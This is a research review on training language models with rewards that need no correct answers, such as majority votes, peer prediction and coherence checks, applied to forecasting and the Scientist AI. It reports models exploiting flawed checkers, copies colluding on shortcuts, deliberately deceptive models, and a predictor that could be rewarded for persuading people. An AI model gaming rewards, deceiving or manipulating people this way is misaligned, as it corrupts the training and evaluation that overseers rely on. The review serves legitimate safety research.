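At each training step, the program calculates how each problem in a batch would change the model's parameters, then adds these changes into a single update. Because all problems share the same parameters, the rest of the batch changes the model's answers to a problem far more than the problem itself does. Wilson and colleagues found that, at practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers. A wrong vote on one problem therefore does little harm unless it pushes the model in the same direction as wrong votes on other problems.

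We can picture each problem's contribution as an arrow. If $B$ arrows all have length 1, and the average cosine of the angle between two of them is $\rho$, the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

When 256 arrows point in unrelated directions, $\rho$ is 0 and their sum has a length of 16. When $\rho$ is 0.022, the length is 41, although any two arrows still look almost unrelated. Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 between the contributions of correct rewards, on problems where the model's majority answer was right. For the errors that the majority vote introduced, the average was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. So the correct part of the signal builds up over a batch while the errors mostly cancel.

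They then compared whole updates on five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. A cosine of 1 means that two updates point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that they are unrelated. Even two updates from correct answers don't agree perfectly if they use different problems. Their cosines ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. Updates from majority votes came about as close to updates from correct answers on a separate set of problems. After correction for the noise of using a limited number of problems, the cosine was between 0.99 and 1.02 for every model. (Values above 1 are estimation error.)

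Wilson and colleagues reversed some correct rewards to show that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. In some tests they chose which rewards to reverse at random. In others they reversed the rewards for the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, which favours short answers on every problem. The table shows the corrected cosines for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with update from correct answers |
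|---|---|---|
| Reversed at random | 10% | 1.00 |
| Reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Reversed at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| Reversed by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Reversed by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Reversed by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Random errors shrink the expected update but don't change its direction. If each reward has a 30% chance of being reversed, the average update is 40% of its error-free length. Errors that follow a shared rule do change the direction, and with 31% of rewards reversed in this way, training would make the model slightly worse. A larger batch doesn't help, because the shared errors grow along with the correct signal.

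Training Qwen3-4B-Base with the majority vote produced the same effect. On 134 of the hardest problems in a separate test set, the model's majority answer was initially wrong for 66. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct for 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected from resampling alone. The model never trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

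He et al. had seen something similar when they trained a model on 32 problems, chosen so that its most common answer before training was wrong on almost all of them. The model became more certain of its wrong answers to those problems, but its accuracy on other competition problems improved.

### How much the counter-evidence covers

Wilson and colleagues' training results also show sharpening. Training with the majority vote helped mostly by making the model give its existing majority answers more often. After 20 steps, the chance that a single answer to a test problem was right had risen by about 24 percentage points with the vote and 26 with the correct answers. But the share of problems on which the majority of 64 answers was right rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with the vote, compared with 84.5% with the correct answers.

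The comparison of updates also leaves out the hardest problems, where one would most expect the majority vote to mislead. If all 16 of the model's answers to a problem are wrong, scoring them against the correct answer produces no update, because they all get the same score, so Wilson and colleagues had to exclude such problems from the cosines. The majority vote can still produce an update on these problems by rewarding the most common wrong answer.

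Wilson and colleagues' run differs from the collapse experiments mainly in how long training lasted. It covered about 5,000 problems in 20 steps of 256 each. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, and their model's accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. In both experiments, training on the majority vote worked almost as well as training on correct answers for a while. The models and settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but Wilson and colleagues stopped before the stage at which the earlier run collapsed.

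Across nine of the training steps, the errors pointed slightly in the same direction. The average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the correct updates and 0.001 for a random reward. If those figures held, the errors would never catch up with the correct signal, however long training continued. So training can collapse only if the errors become more alike as the model changes.

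A habit of answering 0 could explain how errors that initially cancel later take over. On a hard problem, a model's answers may be so scattered that even the most common one has few votes. If the model also answers 0 on a tenth of its attempts at any hard problem, 0 will be the most common answer on some of them. The right answers differ from problem to problem, but the push toward 0 is the same every time, so it builds up. As the model answers 0 more often, 0 wins the vote on easier problems too. Wilson and colleagues didn't follow a run into collapse, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

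Another result from Rahman and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's own most common wrong answers and kept these labels fixed. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, although Llama models did worse once half were wrong. Unlike a majority vote, which changes as the model does, fixed labels can't follow the model toward a single answer. But updating the vote during training also has an advantage. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one, yet provided much less of the correct update.

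The size of the training set also matters, in a way neither theory easily predicts. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but accuracy suffered with 512 or more. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model revisits the same problems until the errors accumulate, yet with 32 problems the model saw each one 600 times without collapsing. A likely reason is that once all the model's answers to a problem match, they earn the same reward, so there is nothing left to reinforce and training on that problem stops. With few problems, the model may reach that point on each of them separately before it learns a shortcut that works on all of them. By He and colleagues' measure, training on 512 problems moved the model twice as far from its starting point as training on 32.

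### From mathematics to forecasting

These results come from small models, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and mostly from the Qwen family. Wilson and colleagues warn that Qwen models can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. The tasks also differ from forecasting. A mathematics problem usually has many possible wrong answers, and errors on different problems are mostly unrelated. A forecaster that exaggerates the chance of dramatic events makes the same kind of mistake on every such question. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail on widely shared misconceptions.

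Developers have mostly trained forecasters on the outcomes of events. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes training rewards based on proper scores for resolved events. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to train a Qwen model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and calibration improved by 30–40%. However, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

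Training on outcomes can make forecasts more coherent even if coherence isn't part of the reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested a forecaster before and after such training, using Paleka and colleagues' checks. The profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the check for "A and B". But the answers became less coherent on the negation check.

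Several researchers have proposed rewarding coherence directly. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests penalising a model by the profit a trader could guarantee. Andrews and Sarkar also suggest using their measure as a training reward, but they haven't tried it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models to be more consistent on multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. A coherent model's probabilities should stay the same on average, because its own answers contain no new information about the world. In practice, the probabilities drifted over the first few answers. Training the model to avoid this drift largely removed it without making the model less accurate.

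The closest experiment to training a forecaster on coherence went less smoothly. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to give probabilities for factual statements. One part of the training rewarded correct answers to questions with known answers. The other penalised the model if its probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't add up to 100%, or if its answer changed when the same question was asked in a different language and format.

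Before training, the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation typically missed adding up to 100% by 47 percentage points, and after training by less than one point. But two of the four runs collapsed, even though the training included some correct answers. Dragonevskiy found that collapsed models either gave every statement a probability of 50% or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. Both patterns earn a perfect score for coherence. In later runs, adding a Brier penalty on statements known to be true or false prevented most of the collapses.

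A model can also reach this kind of empty coherence without being trained for it. Dragonevskiy tested the larger Qwen2.5-7B before this training and found almost no incoherence among its answers to questions in the same format. The model was nearly certain of most of its answers, and the coherence score couldn't show whether that certainty was justified.

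## Can a score without ground truth survive being trained on?

A model can earn the full majority-vote reward by giving the same empty answer to every question. Peer prediction should be harder to exploit this way, because it rewards an answer only for helping an expert predict another participant's answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (January 2026) tested whether training on a peer-prediction score makes a language model more accurate.

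### Repairing a model that had learned to deceive

The researchers first deliberately lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers.

The dataset had 37,079 questions on 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered them, one of them instructed to give false but convincing answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model with only 135 million parameters. Its prompt contained three earlier questions with two copies' answers to each, then a new question with the first copy's answer. It then assigned a probability to the exact text of the second copy's answer. The first copy's score was how much including its answer in the prompt raised the log of that probability.

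The damaged model was trained to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring answers to the same questions. After training on 120,000 such pairs, it recovered most of its lost accuracy. For comparison, the researchers chose pairs with a language-model judge that graded each answer from 1 to 10. Peer prediction with the tiny expert worked better than both a judge of the same size and a judge with 7 billion parameters.

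The researchers conclude that the score is robust against optimisation pressure, but this experiment applied little pressure. The pairs were fixed before training began, so the model couldn't shift its own reference as it does under a majority vote. Three of the four copies were honest, so most low-scoring answers probably came from the deceptive one, and the damaged model mainly had to learn to stop deceiving. It probably didn't learn anything new, since the same training had little effect on ordinary Llama models. A very weak expert can separate sincere answers from deceptive ones well enough to undo bad training, but we don't know what would happen after thousands of updates on a continually recalculated score.

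### Scoring models that never trained on the score

The training had so little effect on ordinary models that the researchers suspected these models already answer much as the score rewards. If so, the score could also evaluate them. The researchers say theory alone wouldn't predict this. That is true of the theorem about incentives, but the data-processing inequality holds however a model was trained.

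The models scored were Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the expert had 7 billion. Across models and subjects, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.50. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology but 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy.

The choice of expert also matters. In a test on individual answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the score's correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Judges showed the opposite pattern, reaching 0.24 with 7 billion parameters. (Correlations with a right-or-wrong result tend to be low even for a useful score.)

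Weak experts were also better at spotting deception. Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times the expert's size. The researchers explain that a strong expert can work out the answer by itself, so another participant's answer adds little. A weak expert has to rely on that answer, so a misleading one lowers the participant's score more.

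The paper recommends choosing an expert by testing several on tasks with known answers. That is sensible, but it means the method still needs some ground truth. A developer who picked the strongest available expert without testing it could end up with a score that favours wrong answers.

### Do copies of a model deviate alone or together?

The theorems cover a participant who considers lying while the others stay honest. The researchers acknowledge that collusion remains an open problem. Their version of the mechanism drops Schoenebeck and Yu's protection against collusion to make scores more stable.

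Another experiment varied the number of liars among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the liars outscored the honest participants once two lied. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants lied, and the results were mixed when three did. The training experiment had only one liar, so it didn't test these harder cases.

When a developer trains a model on agreement among its own copies, the copies in a sense deviate both alone and together. The training program typically credits each answer with its own score and treats the other answers as fixed, so it favors changes that would benefit a copy if it changed alone. But the copies share their weights, so the update changes them all, and in the next round every copy is scored against others that have changed in the same way.

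Suppose two honest copies answer balanced yes-or-no questions, are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, so that they agree 68% of the time. They could instead use a shortcut, such as answering "yes" whenever the question has an even number of words. A copy that does this alone agrees with an honest peer only 50% of the time. But if every copy uses the shortcut on a randomly chosen share $h$ of questions, the rates of agreement with a peer are

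$$0.5 + 0.5h \ \text{ for a shortcut answer}, \qquad 0.68 - 0.18h \ \text{ for an honest one}.$$

The shortcut earns a higher reward once $h$ exceeds about 26%. A reward for agreement therefore pushes the copies back toward honesty when $h$ is below that level and toward the shortcut when it is above. This means a truthful equilibrium protects against bad habits that start out rare, but not against those already common among the copies. That limits its protection for copies of one model, because they share all their habits.

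An expert provides some protection. If it detects the shortcut, it can predict each answer without help, and the copies score zero. But if it detects only that the copies always agree, each answer raises its forecast from 50% to 100% and scores 0.693 nats, about ten times the 0.066 that honest copies score. Weak experts were the best at detecting deception in these experiments, but they may also be the most likely to miss a subtle shortcut.

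### Using a reference that doesn't change

One remedy is to compare the model with a reference that stays fixed during training. Copies of the model then can't converge on an uninformative answer by matching one another. But the model still learns to reproduce the reference's errors, and any flaw in the scoring remains for training to exploit.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with imperfect rewards and concludes that the damage depends less on how often a reward is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one controlled experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and training on it cut accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. In another case, a judge tended to approve answers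 that opened as if they were about to reason, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

Freezing the scorer may not delay its exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that rewarded a model for its own certainty. The model began exploiting a frozen copy of the scorer at around step 100, while a scorer that changed along with the model held up throughout the 150-step run. But longer runs with the changing scorer collapsed elsewhere.

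A reference from a different developer should share fewer of the model's habits, but probably still more than one would hope. One study in the review found that nine leading language-model judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that its method still detected deception among models from three different families, but that test did not involve training models on the score.

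### Adding some correct answers

A developer can also obtain correct answers for some of the training questions. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for 20% of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They first confirmed that wrong majority votes cause the collapse, since training stayed stable when they removed the problems the majority got wrong. When they kept those problems, the share of correct votes fell steadily before accuracy dropped sharply. This fits the conjecture that errors which at first cancel out later dominate.

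Which 20% to choose depends on how much a correct answer would change the rewards. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gives the same wrong answer four times. If three of the other answers are correct, replacing the majority vote with the correct answer reverses much of what the model would have learned. By Wang and colleagues' measure, this change is almost twice as large as when none of the eight answers is correct, because then the correction only stops the model from learning the wrong answer and there is no right answer to reward.

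The table shows average accuracy on six sets of competition problems for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Correct answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers where they change the rewards most, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
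| Correct answers for a predicted 20%, doubtful votes dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Providing correct answers for a random 20% of problems didn't prevent collapse, but providing them for the problems where they changed the rewards the most largely did. The averages understate the difference, probably because the study looks for the best point in each run, before any collapse. Choosing those problems requires knowing all the correct answers in advance, so nobody could do it in practice. Wang and colleagues' practical method trains small classifiers to predict which majority votes are wrong and which corrections would matter most. It also discards the remaining votes that look unreliable, so its success isn't due to well-chosen answers alone. In fact, training on only the random 20% worked better than adding majority votes for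 the other problems.

A forecaster's developer has less choice, because outcomes arrive only for questions that resolve. The outcomes that would correct the most harmful errors may come from questions about the distant future, and nobody can obtain those outcomes yet. But the developer can still leave out the doubtful votes.

### Checking answers from outside

Another remedy is to let the model propose an answer but have something else check it. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. If the system could prove the model's majority answer to a problem, it rewarded that answer. If not, it slightly penalized the majority answer and rewarded whichever of the model's other answers were more common.

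They compared this with other ways of handling an inconclusive check. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming and general abilities.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof check, otherwise no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof check, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof check, otherwise favour other answers | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
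| Correct answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The full method did about as well as training on correct answers. Falling back on the majority vote did worse than using the vote alone. Chen and colleagues stress this result and say it happens because the fallback reinforces false consensus. But the two methods are identical by their formula, because both reward the majority answer whether or not the check succeeds. The differences of 4 and 7 points on the Qwen models must therefore come from chance or from training details that the formula leaves out. The full method's lead of 1 to 3 points over the majority vote could have similar causes, although it appears on all three models.

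About 15% of the answers the check approved were wrong, compared with 24% for a language-model judge. Lean doesn't accept faulty proofs, but another program has to translate each problem into formal language first, and it can mistranslate. He and colleagues argue that outside checks are still the more promising route, because a proof checker or compiler doesn't get worse as the model changes. They also had a model check its own solutions to puzzles that ask for a sum reaching a target number, which are much easier to check than to solve. The accuracy of this reward dipped at about step 200 but then recovered, and the model kept improving.

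Forecasting rarely offers this advantage. A program can check the arithmetic behind a forecast, or whether a past event occurred as claimed, but it can't prove that an event has a 30% chance. Coherence is an outside check because the laws of probability don't change as the model trains. But unlike a valid proof, coherence doesn't show that an answer is right.

### Stopping early

Accuracy often rises before it collapses, so a developer could stop training in time. The majority-vote reward can't be used to decide when, because it keeps rising while accuracy falls. A fixed number of steps wouldn't work either, because models collapse at different times. He et al. tested seven models with settings chosen to speed up collapse, and the share of accurate rewards fell below 1% after between 14 and 195 steps, depending on the model.

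They propose using this number to predict which models will benefit most from training on correct answers, and it predicted this well. They describe it as needing no known answers, but they define an accurate reward by comparing it with the reward that the correct answer would give. The number also can't be used to decide when to stop training, because it is available only after the model has collapsed.

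An alternative is to track accuracy on some questions with known answers and stop training when it begins to fall. For a forecaster, these could be questions that have already resolved, if the model hasn't seen the outcomes. This takes far fewer known answers than training on outcomes, but it detects only failures that also appear on those questions, and a model could stay accurate on elections while becoming less accurate on questions about the next century.

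### Keeping one score out of training

When there are no outcomes at all, a developer might train on one score and keep another as a test, because a score loses much of its value as evidence once a model has trained on it. Suppose that half of a group of models are accurate, and that 80% of the accurate models and 20% of the others pass a coherence test. A model that passes then has an 80% chance of being accurate. If developers then train all the models to be coherent, and 99% of the accurate ones and 97% of the others pass, a model that passes has about a 50.5% chance of being accurate. A model that fails still has only a 25% chance.

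High accuracy before training doesn't prevent this loss. According to Gupta and Joshi, one answer checker was far more accurate than a common rule-based one but improved results by only 0.8 points when used as a reward. They also cite a model trained on a score for its reasoning steps. Rephrasing its responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of what the model had learned was a style that the scorer rewarded.

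A score kept out of training can reveal such problems only if the shortcuts that raise the training score don't also raise the test score. Suppose a developer trains copies of a model to agree and keeps the negation check as a test. Copies that learn to answer 99% to everything fail the check, because a claim and its negation then add up to 198%, but copies that learn to answer 50% to everything pass. Mutual information with a different model's answers would catch both failures, though not a misconception that the two models share.

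Some evidence suggests that an unused check can be informative. Paleka and colleagues' negation repair made GPT-4o mini less accurate and also led to more violations of the conditional check, which the repair didn't use. But the repair was applied to finished answers, so it didn't test the effect of training.

The developer also has to avoid using the test score to make decisions. If she tries twenty training runs and releases the one with the best test score, she has selected for that score too. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more broadly that if models, their training tasks and their evaluators all develop together, they may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

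The Scientist AI would face this problem from the start, because its training works by removing inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues also want training to penalise explanations whose stated probabilities don't support the conclusion. Low inconsistency in the finished predictor would therefore mainly confirm that the training worked. Coherence on kinds of questions absent from training would be somewhat better evidence, since it would show that the coherence generalises, but it still couldn't reveal errors in the posterior itself.

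### Would an agreement reward fit the Scientist AI?

Bengio and colleagues ban feedback from deployed outputs, but this may not exclude an agreement reward, because a developer can calculate agreement without deploying the answers. Removing inconsistencies also involves comparing the model's current answers with one another, so an agreement reward can't be objectionable just because it uses current answers.

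Whether the reward moves the best possible answer away from the posterior matters more. A penalty for giving different probabilities to two wordings of the same claim doesn't, because the posterior gives both the same probability. A penalty on the squared distance between the probabilities of two copies trained on the same data doesn't either. Either penalty could be added to an objective that already has the posterior as its only optimum without moving that optimum. A majority-vote reward would move it, by pushing a posterior probability of 60% toward 100%.

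Scoring a predictor by its agreement with a crowd can break the rule on deployed outputs even if the developer never trains on those outputs directly. Suppose the predictor publishes a forecast of 70% when the crowd's forecast is 50%, and forecasters who read it move the crowd to 60%. The predictor's squared distance from the crowd falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because of its own influence. Later training that rewards this closeness would reward the predictor for persuading people. To avoid this, the developer would have to use crowd forecasts made before anyone saw the predictor's answer.

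The rule also limits the remedies, because it forbids choosing between saved versions of a predictor based on their errors after deployment. A developer who wants to use new outcomes to decide when to stop training therefore has to keep the test forecasts private until the questions resolve.
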